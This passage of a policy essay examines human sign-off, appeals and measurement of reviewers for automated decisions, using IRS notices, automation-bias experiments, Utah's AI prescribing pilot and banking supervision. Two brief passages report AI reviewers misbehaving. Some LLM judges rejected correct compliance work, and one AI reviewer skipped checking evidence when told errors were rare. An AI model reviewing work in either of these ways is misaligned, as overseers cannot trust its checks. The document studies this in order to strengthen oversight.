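The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems used for purposes on its high-risk list, which include recruitment, promotion, credit scoring, public benefits and border control. The list doesn't mention a supervisor's approval of bank managers, which probably falls outside it. A lawyer could argue that the supervisor is evaluating job candidates, but that part of the list is about recruitment and relationships at work. A simple checklist would be outside the Act altogether, because the Act doesn't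 count software that only follows rules written by people as AI.

As a result, a bank's AI for choosing whom to promote must meet the strict requirements, while a supervisor's AI that could block the same promotion probably need not. The duties for high-risk systems include telling people that the system is helping to decide about them. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement in May 2026 to set fixed dates for this duty. The resulting amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A supervisor that uses AI to assess bankers could voluntarily give the same notice at very little cost.

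### How a US "math error" notice works

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must usually send a formal notice before it demands more tax. The notice gives the taxpayer 90 days to go to the Tax Court, and the taxpayer doesn't have to pay before the court decides. For "mathematical or clerical errors", though, the IRS can change the return at once and send a letter afterwards.

Suppose Elena claims a credit for her daughter but swaps two digits of the girl's Social Security number. The IRS finds no match, removes the credit and cuts Elena's refund by $1,200. If she asks the IRS within 60 days to reverse the change, it must do so, and to remove the credit again it has to use the ordinary procedure. If she misses the deadline, she generally has to pay any disputed tax, claim it back and, if the IRS refuses, sue for a refund, though few people would hire a lawyer over $1,200.

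The law defines 27 types of these errors. Some are sums that don't add up, which software can safely correct. Others are mismatches with government records, where the record may be wrong or the mistake harmless. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, accepts automatic corrections for missing schedules, exceeded dollar limits and mismatches with certain reliable government data. But it opposes the Treasury's repeated requests for the power to add new types by regulation. The Treasury's proposal included mismatches with private databases, which might have brought the procedure closer to Robodebt.

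The IRS typically issues several million math error notices a year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). By comparison, it closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. Not every correction is fully automatic. In 2021, for instance, staff checked claims for several tax credits by hand, which delayed refunds, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Part I*.

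### How often the corrections are wrong

The best evidence is old and covers only one type of error, a missing or incorrect taxpayer number for a dependant, as in Elena's case. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #12* describes a 2011 study in which the IRS eventually reversed 55% of its corrections of this error. The IRS could have avoided 56% of those reversed corrections, or about 31 of every 100 corrections it made, by checking its own data first.

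The study also examined people who received no refund and whose corrections the IRS never reversed. The IRS's own records would have justified the full refund in 41% of these cases and at least part of it in another 11%. More than 40,000 people may have lost money they were entitled to, an average of $1,274 each and about $50 million in total.

Error rates for other types of correction could be much lower, especially for plain arithmetic, but the IRS has not been able to say whether they are. When the Taxpayer Advocate Service asked it to measure reversals, the IRS replied that it could count them but could not tell for certain which ones resulted from a math error, because its staff had no specific code for recording that. It also declined to check earlier years' returns for a child's correct number, although it does look elsewhere on the same return. An agency that sends millions of corrections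 should know how many it later reverses, and adding a code to track them seems like little work.

### A new law on clearer notices

For years, many tax notices gave only a generic explanation or listed several possible errors without identifying the one that applied. More than five million notices once failed to mention the right to object within 60 days, according to a June report to Congress (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026). A person who receives such a notice may well assume that the tax office has checked the return and must be right.

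Congress responded with *Public Law 119–39* (2025), which applies to notices sent after 25 November 2026. In these notices, the IRS must name the exact line of the return, describe the error in plain language and show how each affected amount changes. It can no longer send a list of possible errors. It must also print the deadline in bold 14-point type next to the taxpayer's address on the first page, and let people object in writing, electronically, by telephone or in person.

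Elena's old notice might have described a dependant's number as "missing or invalid". The new one should identify the wrong line and state how much of her credit the IRS removed. She can then compare the number with her daughter's card and call the IRS, instead of guessing which of several documents to send.

The law makes the letters clearer but doesn't make the corrections more accurate. Peters (2026), in *A Flashlight in the Black Box of Tax*, reads it as requiring an IRS agent to review each taxpayer's file, but the text contains no such duty. Peters argues more convincingly that a taxpayer who misses the deadline because of a defective notice may be able to challenge it at a hearing about collecting the debt. But if the IRS has only reduced a refund, there is no debt to collect, so there is no hearing. A simple amendment would start the 60 days only once the IRS has sent a notice that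 complies with the law.

### Why a right to object is not enough

People have to receive a notice, understand it, realise that it might be wrong and find the time to respond, and some drop out at each step. Many math error notices concern credits for families on low incomes, who can least afford professional advice. Taxpayers who want to see someone in person usually need an appointment, and in the 2026 filing season, IRS staff answered only 61% of the 1.2 million calls to the appointment line.

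An experiment with a different IRS procedure shows how low the response can be even when people stand to gain money. The IRS had frozen some taxpayers' refunds until they proved their identity. The Taxpayer Advocate Service sent letters offering help to people who were probably entitled to the money but had not proved their identity in three years. Just over 7% then proved their identity, about 2.3 times the rate in the comparison group (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). This group was particularly hard to reach, and some of the returns may have been fraudulent, so the rate for ordinary notices is probably higher.

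When few people object, a system also looks more accurate than it is. Suppose an authority sends 100,000 automatic corrections, 20,000 of them wrong, and one in ten of the people wrongly corrected objects. If the authority counted only those 2,000 objections as errors, it would calculate an error rate of 2% instead of 20%.

| Change | Wrong corrections put right or avoided | Wrong corrections that remain |
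|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Clearer letters double the share who object | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Checking its own records first prevents half the errors | 11,000 | 9,000 |

If nothing changes, the authority reverses only 2% of its corrections and might conclude that the other 98% were right. Clearer letters help 2,000 more people, while checking the records first helps 9,000 more because it doesn't depend on anyone answering a letter. The Taxpayer Advocate Service therefore wants the IRS to search all the information it holds before it makes an automatic correction. It also wants to rule out automatic correction of clerical errors whenever someone has to evaluate documents.

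### What a workable appeal needs

Even a careful authority will make some mistakes, so people need a good way to challenge its decisions. The reasons have to be specific enough for someone to see what to dispute. A banker who is told only "You do not meet the suitability criteria" has nothing to answer. If the reason given is "The register shows a fine of €2,000 on 4 May 2024", the banker can reply that the fine belongs to somebody else with the same name.

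People also need enough time to object, and how much depends on what they have to find. Sixty days is plenty for checking a child's Social Security number but may be too short for getting payslips from an employer that has closed. The authority should accept late objections from people who were in hospital or never received the letter.

An authority's delays should not use up the applicant's time either. When the IRS rejects a claim for a refund, the taxpayer normally has two years to sue. An internal appeal does not pause this deadline, and it takes 337 days on average, almost half of the two years. Once the deadline passes, the law forbids the IRS to pay, even if it agrees that the claim was right. Taxpayers can ask the IRS to extend the deadline, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that many of them, and possibly some IRS employees, don't know this.

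The person who hears the appeal must be able to change the result, which takes more than formal authority. A reviewer who sees only the data that the software used will usually reach the same answer. If a banker says that a fine belongs to someone else, the reviewer must be able to call the authority that imposed it and have time to do so. A supervisor could give each reviewer 12 appeals a week instead of 60 and check how many decisions they change. If they never change any, either the software is very accurate or the appeal is a formality.

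Enforcement should normally pause until the reviewer has decided. Article 22 doesn't require this, so an authority could respect somebody's right to contest a debt while deducting it from their wages. A timely objection to a math error notice gives more protection, because it cancels the extra tax until the IRS has gone through the ordinary procedure. A pause helps much less when an application is refused, because suspending the refusal doesn't grant the permit. These applicants benefit more from a quick decision. Pausing enforcement can also be dangerous, as when an order closes a food stall that has made customers ill. The stall should stay closed, but an official should hear the appeal within a day or two.

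Finally, when an appeal reveals a fault in the software, the authority has to look for other people with the same problem. The Robodebt agency failed to do this when it corrected individual debts but kept the formula. Finding them requires records of why each decision changed. The new American law may produce some of these records, because by May 2027 the IRS must start a trial of sending notices by certified or registered mail and report to Congress on how many corrections it reversed, broken down by type of error.

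An authority could also commit in advance to suspending any rule if reviewers reverse more than, say, 5% of a random sample of its results. It would then recheck earlier cases, including those of people who never objected. For mistakes like Elena's, the IRS could search previous returns for each child's correct number and pay the missing refunds without waiting for parents to write.

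## Whether human sign-off catches errors

Human sign-off is supposed to stop mistakes before they affect anyone, whereas appeals correct them afterwards. In experiments, reviewers catch many of a machine's obvious errors but often miss those that take knowledge or effort to find, and they also reject some correct advice. An authority therefore can't assume that sign-off makes its decisions more accurate.

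### Two reasons to require a signature

An authority may require a signature to catch mistakes or to establish who is accountable for the decision. Suppose software recommends approving a branch director's transfer, and an official signs the approval. If the director turns out to be under investigation for fraud, the authority knows whom to ask. The signature is useful for this even if the official never opened the file, but in that case it did nothing to prevent the mistake.

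Someone can be accountable for automated decisions without approving each one. In Finland, the officials who write and approve the rules answer for the results. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, separates accountability from case-by-case approval in companies' internal reviews. Software can carry out a review if somebody with the authority to allow it has done so, and the organisation remains accountable. If an authority only wants to make responsibility clear, naming the official in charge of the system is cheaper and more honest than requiring sign-off on every case.

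A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. According to Green, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Petra might get the blame for the director's approval even if she had two minutes for the file and no access to criminal records. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for the checks she could make, and her managers for the rest.

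Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. That is sensible, and later experiments make it clearer when an agency could do this.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice from a machine or miss a problem it did not flag. But people don't always trust a machine more than a colleague. In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

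A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, possibly because the Dutch child benefits scandal had just made officials more alert to discrimination.

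*'Just like I thought'* tested a realistic mock system for predicting crime with Dutch police officers. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. An officer who is wrong about a neighbourhood in the same way as the software will approve its mistake, so sign-off works best when the reviewer and the software tend to make different errors.

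### Recruiters and bankers who saw a biased recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done many sums or had repaid a lot.

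One group chose without help. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no apparent difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who chose without help tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

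The professionals also ignored much of the useful advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Those with an AI earned no more than those without one, so those who used the generic AI picked up its bias without gaining from its accuracy.

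Choosing strangers in an online game is different from hiring a colleague, and the effect might be smaller in a bank that checks its lending for discrimination. But in follow-up interviews, some participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

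### Which errors people notice

Reviewers find some types of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. An official who checks figures that software has extracted from a bank's disclosures does similar work, though usually with more training.

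Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the number came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the rules, such as a figure for part of a company where the rules accepted only figures for the whole company. Comparing two numbers is easy, but software can do that too, so an authority most needs a person to catch the errors that the reviewers missed most often.

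Extra work also discouraged people from objecting. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers than the others. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

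Officials can face the same incentive. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), one participant worried that caseworkers using a benefits system called Avola might have to justify every disagreement with it to quality-assurance staff. A tired caseworker is likely to agree with the system if disagreeing means writing a page of reasons and agreeing takes one click. An authority could instead ask caseworkers for one sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree.

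Even reviewers who notice an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was right. An authority should therefore count how many wrong decisions its reviewers change rather than how many doubts they raise.

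### Doctors who received wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

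| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study compared how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done with none.

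Doctors who use language models can make the same mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult the model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, those whose model gave error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those whose model made errors scored 14 percentage points lower. All the doctors had received training in AI, so the trial shows that training was not enough to prevent automation bias. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't support the newsletter's conclusion that training can't overcome the bias.

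### When people and software do better together

Whether a person with AI advice makes better decisions than one working alone depends largely on how often the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

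Suppose, for illustration, that an official decides 80% of files correctly without software, 95% when software gives the right advice and 50% when it gives the wrong advice.

| Software is right | Official alone | Software alone | Official with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 80% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% of the time | 80% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 98% of the time | 80% | 98% | 94.1% |

The official does worse with the poor software and much better with the 90% software. With the best software, requiring sign-off lowers accuracy, because the official rejects 5% of a very large number of correct answers and corrects only half of a small number of wrong ones. An authority might still want the official to sign off if the software's errors are much more harmful than the ones the official introduces.

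The experiments often resemble the last row. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people with an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people without them, but significantly worse than the algorithm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the reasoning of 50 doctors. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a later trial in which the same kind of help led to a modest improvement. Both trials used models that are now far out of date, and a stronger model probably makes it harder for a doctor to add anything by reading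 the same text.

People add most when they have information the software lacks. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a British public-sector worker recalled a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and if the social worker had not read it, the client might not have received the right care plan. A reviewer who had seen only the summary could not have spotted the error.

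People may also copy less in real workplaces than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply pasting in the chatbot's text, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

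### Workload and where to put the reviewer

Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Earlier research summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are more likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Before requiring sign-off, an authority should therefore measure how long the expected checks take and hire enough people to do them.

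An agency could also ask officials to check fewer things at a time. In May 2026, Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority said that banks should have people check AI processes at many points, not just at the end, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*. Canale's experiment suggests why. Language models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass several reviews. The best model completed 95% of the individual reviews correctly but got every review right in only 77% of the projects. A person who checks only at the end has to find an error that could have entered at any stage.

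A fixed-rule program that received the same facts in structured form passed all 1,700 reviews, so officials would have had nothing to correct. If a language model extracts facts from letters and fixed-rule software then applies the law, Petra's time is better spent checking the extracted facts against the letters than approving the final result.

Another AI could do some of the checking, but it has its own weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models that were overseeing compliance tasks. Long, elaborate records led some models to confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the models miss errors. An authority would have to test an AI reviewer just as it tests people.

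### How to measure reviewers

The most direct test is for the authority to add files with known errors to the normal queue and count how many the reviewers stop, while making sure that none of the planted decisions takes effect. A precise estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

The result also depends on which errors the authority plants. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studied how much time AI saves, warns that planted errors can overstate how many real ones a reviewer would find. Missing information is especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were passages Litvak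 had deleted. A supervisor should therefore plant some files with omissions, such as a director's declaration that leaves out a relative who borrows from the branch.

An authority can also count overrides, the cases in which a reviewer rejects the software's proposal. A sudden fall in overrides is a useful warning. But as with appeals, a low rate can mean either accurate software or careless reviewers, and the overrides themselves may be wrong. *Man and machine* reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, which doesn't show whether they were right to reject the other 30%. To check whether its reviewers decide correctly, the authority has to investigate samples of both overrides and approvals. Comparing override rates between groups of applicants could also reveal selective adherence.

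Time per case is easy to record and can show that an official did not read the file, as when someone signs off 40 pages in 15 seconds. Longer times are less informative. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the answers they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, although those who spent longest on the task as a whole did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for other differences. A minimum reviewing time would therefore be a poor rule, because an official can wait it out without paying attention to the case.

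Recording whether the reviewer opened the evidence is more useful. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer that could look up the figures behind a draft. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told that 3% of drafts were wrong, but always checked something when told the true figure, 30%. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, and all the errors it missed were in reviews where it had not looked. People may behave differently, but an authority can easily tell its staff the software's real error rate and log which documents they open. The log won't show whether they understood what they read.

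Finally, officials can record their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance. It also lets the authority count how often the software leads an official to change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. But an official who decides every file from scratch saves no time, so an authority might use this method for one file in 20, chosen at random. The method misses any error that the official and the software both make, for example because both rely on an outdated register.

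These measurements need repeating because reviewers' behavior can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later gradually returned to their old habits, a change that a test in the first month would have missed.

Officials should also review some files that the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments of SNAP, the American food benefit. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing the files it flagged brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate, while combining this with ordinary reviews brought down 25. The result depends on assumed error rates, but in any system, reviewers can't correct mistakes in files they never see.

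### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

An authority may want to start with human sign-off and remove it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

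If reviewers at one of these stages find no errors in n cases, an error rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at 95% confidence. For 100 patients, that is 3%. If the AI got 3% of prescriptions wrong, it would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of getting 100 in a row right, and a higher error rate would make that even less likely.

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the plausible rate doubles.

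| Cases with no errors found | Plausible error rate if reviewers catch every error | Plausible error rate if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 3% | Up to 6% |
| 500 | Up to 0.6% | Up to 1.2% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.2% |

The first 100 patients are enough to expose a system as badly broken as Michigan's fraud software, but far too few to detect rare errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, it has a 61% chance of making none in the first 500. At 10,000 prescriptions a month, it would make about ten such mistakes monthly.

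The weekly samples add evidence slowly. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, checking 3,000 would take almost three years. If the company changed the AI during that time, the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version. The physician could learn more from the same number of checks by choosing some patients at random and others because their cases are unusual, as long as the two sets of results stay separate.

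The overall error rate can also hide a problem in a small group. Acne, for example, can look different on dark skin. If 40 of the first 500 patients have dark skin and the physician finds no errors among them, that group's error rate could still plausibly be about 7%.

Some harm will appear only after the review. For example, a patient may develop a painful rash three weeks after a physician approves a cream. Those running the pilot should therefore follow up with patients before moving to the next stage, instead of counting only the physician's approvals.

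For mild skin treatments, Utah's stages are a reasonable start, because most patients can stop using a cream that irritates them. They would be a poor model for decisions where rare errors do serious harm. A banking supervisor that handles 300 transfers a year would need ten years without an error to show that its software wrongly approves no more than one director in 1,000. It could get results much sooner by testing the software on old files, but it would have to investigate what happened to the directors afterwards, because the officials who approved them may have missed the same problems.

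## Sorting supervisory tasks by discretion and stakes

Human sign-off takes staff time, and reviewers miss many errors, so a supervisor should require it only where the benefit justifies the time. Some published schemes sort tasks by how much judgement they need, and others by the risks of the software or the harm to the organisation that uses it. The schemes differ on whether discretion should rule out automation or only call for stronger safeguards.

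### How much judgement a task needs

Dutch officials once decided every application for a student grant individually. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided anybody who could afford a car could pay for their own education. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers gradually took over. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

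Bovens and Zouridis sort public agencies by how much officials are involved in individual cases. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, officials decide cases themselves. In a "screen-level" one, they use a computer that settles much of the outcome. In a "system-level" one, software handles routine cases without them, and its designers have the influence that officials used to have. For example, the designers of the student grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court rejected their interpretation.

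Automation removed officials' leniency as well as their prejudices. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if a traffic sign was missing, but a system introduced in 1990 set fixed fines regardless of circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust.

Automation is expected to be easiest where the law has an "if this, then that" form and one large agency handles many similar cases, and harder where the law only lists interests that an official must weigh. This is a prediction about where automation will happen, and it doesn't show where automation is a good idea.

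Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, sort tasks by how much discretion someone needs to do them well. Issuing a parking ticket needs little, and intervening in a domestic dispute needs much more. They recommend automating tasks that need little discretion and using AI to support people in the others. They admit that nobody knows at what level of discretion people become more effective than software.

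They also point out that software is cheaper than people at any task it can complete, however much discretion the task involves, so a large saving is no evidence that a task is suitable for automation. They would judge each use by its efficiency, effectiveness, fairness, manageability and political acceptability.

Ferrari Zumbini combines the two approaches. A decision can be human, automated or hybrid, and in each case the law may or may not leave discretion. A speed camera fine is automated and leaves none, while a benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI score is a hybrid decision with discretion. Officials still make some non-discretionary decisions by hand, perhaps because the authority has no suitable software. Authorities can also split a complex decision, giving the technical part to software and the value judgements to a person.

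Hybrid decisions are not always a safe compromise. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study from 2000 in which decisions were legally better when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. An authority that splits a decision should therefore tell officials which points the software has not checked.

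### Risks of the software and risks to the organisation

Azzutti and Batista's *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision* proposes risk tiers modelled on the EU's AI Act. The tiers are based on what a system is for, what data it uses, how independently it acts and how hard it is to understand.

- Systems that collect data or do calculations by fixed rules carry little or no risk and need few safeguards.
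- Systems that are somewhat opaque and autonomous, or that use personal data to recommend or make decisions, carry a high risk. They need an impact assessment, transparency and a person in the loop.
- Supervisors should not use systems that they can't meaningfully control or understand.

The risk here is to good administration, which includes giving reasons that a bank can contest. It is separate from the size of the loss from a mistake. Under these tiers, a simple checklist for approving the transfer of Marta, the branch director, would probably be high-risk because it uses personal data to make a decision. It would therefore require a person in the loop, even though anyone can follow its rules. That requirement makes much more sense for a system that gives Marta a suitability score nobody can explain.

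*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from a research laboratory of the bank Santander, measures what an organisation might lose by automating a job. Its protocol scores each risk from 0 to 1 and stops at the first test the job fails.

| Test | The job fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves less than 15% | Keep the human role |
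| Expertise | The risk of losing staff's know-how is 0.70 or more | Keep the human role |
| Resilience | The risk of being unable to cope with failures is 0.70 or more | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | The regulatory risk is 0.70 or more | Software acts, a person supervises |
| Trust | The risk of losing trust is 0.70 or more | Software assists, a person decides |
| All four risks | Their weighted average is 0.60 or more | Software acts, a person supervises |

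In the illustrative examples, entering invoices passes every test, with an average risk of 0.10. Sorting incidents scores 0.82 for resilience, so people keep doing it. Coaching managers scores 0.83 for trust, so software may only assist.

Because the protocol applies the regulation test before the trust test, a riskier job can get less human control. A job that fails only the trust test needs a person to decide. If it also fails the regulation test, the protocol stops there and lets software act under supervision. The protocol also gives too little weight to harm to other people. The damage from errors makes up at most 0.3 of the expertise score, and the effect on customers at most 0.4 of the regulation score. A task in which mistakes are disastrous could therefore pass both tests if it is easy to document and no regulator requires a person.

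The weights and thresholds come from discussions among the laboratory's experts, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have no results yet from checking them against past automation decisions. They acknowledge that two analysts might score the same job differently, and that an organisation could adjust the settings to justify a cost-saving decision it had already made.

One of the protocol's ideas would still be useful to supervisors. Each step of a process may be safe to automate by itself, but automating all of them can leave nobody who knows how to do the work. The protocol issues a warning when software does steps that account for at least 80% of the working time, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in the process. A supervisor that automates transfers could keep its officials in practice by having them decide a random sample of transfers from scratch.

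### Whether discretion should rule out automation

The schemes treat a discretionary decision, such as approving a new board member, quite differently.

| Scheme | What it measures | What it implies for a discretionary decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bovens and Zouridis | Human involvement in individual cases | Automation is difficult until detailed rules replace the discretion |
| Young and colleagues | Discretion the task needs | Software supports a person |
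| Azzutti and Batista | Purpose, data, autonomy and opacity of the software | Software can help if a person stays in the loop and can understand it |
| Ferrari Zumbini | Who decides, and whether the law leaves discretion | A hybrid decision is possible, with safeguards designed for it |
| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Risks to the organisation | Discretion matters only through the scores, mainly the one for expertise |

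Germany prohibits full automation where officials have discretion, and Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Spanish region of Aragon adopted a similar ban in 2021. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion*, also wants AI to support officials without replacing them, because software that relies on statistical patterns can mishandle unusual cases and weaken people's claim to individual consideration.

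Covilla would allow AI to exercise some discretion, with conditions that depend on how the decision affects people. An Italian court took a similar view in 2019. It accepted that an algorithm could assign teachers to schools even where the decision involved discretion, as long as the process was transparent and did not discriminate. A stricter Italian law from 2025 allows public authorities to use AI only to support human decisions.

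The best argument for treating discretion separately from stakes is that discretion makes errors hard to count. If a rule requires a report by 30 June, anyone can check whether the software correctly marked it late. But when two experienced officials disagree about whether a candidate has enough experience, there may be no correct answer to compare with the software's. A supervisor could measure how often the software agrees with officials, but that would treat the officials' habits as the standard.

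This is a strong reason not to let software refuse people on discretionary grounds, but a weaker reason to stop it granting small favours. Suppose a supervisor "may" give a bank three more days to file a routine report. If the supervisor decides to grant every bank's first request each year, software can do this without harming anyone, and an official can consider any further requests. A strict ban on automating discretionary decisions would require an official to approve the first requests too. When a decision is discretionary, software should therefore normally not be allowed to refuse, and whether it may approve should depend on the stakes.

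### When reviewing every case pays

A supervisor can estimate whether human review is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the losses it prevents. Let p be the machine's error rate, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an uncaught error and r the cost of a review. Reviewing every case pays when

p × c × L > r

Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers catch 40% of the errors and each review costs €30. Reviewing 1,000 cases would then cost €30,000 and catch four of the software's ten errors.

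| Loss from an uncaught error | Loss prevented per case | Cost of a review | Review every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €20 | €30 | No, a sample is enough |
| €7,500 | €30 | €30 | Break-even |
| €100,000 | €400 | €30 | Yes |

The supervisor still needs the sample in the first row, because otherwise it won't notice if the error rate rises from 1% to 5%.

Exception routing, in which people review only the riskier cases, can work better than reviewing everything or nothing. Suppose each error causes a loss of €5,000 and a tenth of the files contain six of the ten errors, perhaps because they come from banks with poor records. The error rate in those files is 6%, so each review prevents an average loss of €120. In the other 900 files, it prevents less than €9.

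Reviewers also reject some correct decisions. If they do this in one case in 200 and each mistake costs €5,000, the average cost of a review rises by about €25. Reviewing every case would then save money only if an uncaught error cost more than about €13,700.

Appeals reduce L because they correct some errors. For example, a wrongful refusal might cost an applicant €12,000 if it stands, but only €2,000 in delay and effort if an appeal succeeds.

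| Wrongful refusals that appeals correct | Average loss | Loss that a review prevents per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | €12,000 | €48 |
| 10% | €11,000 | €44 |
| 60% | €6,000 | €24 |

If a review costs €30, a good appeals process makes it unnecessary to review every refusal, but only if most people with a good case appeal. L stays high for wrongful approvals because hardly anyone appeals them.

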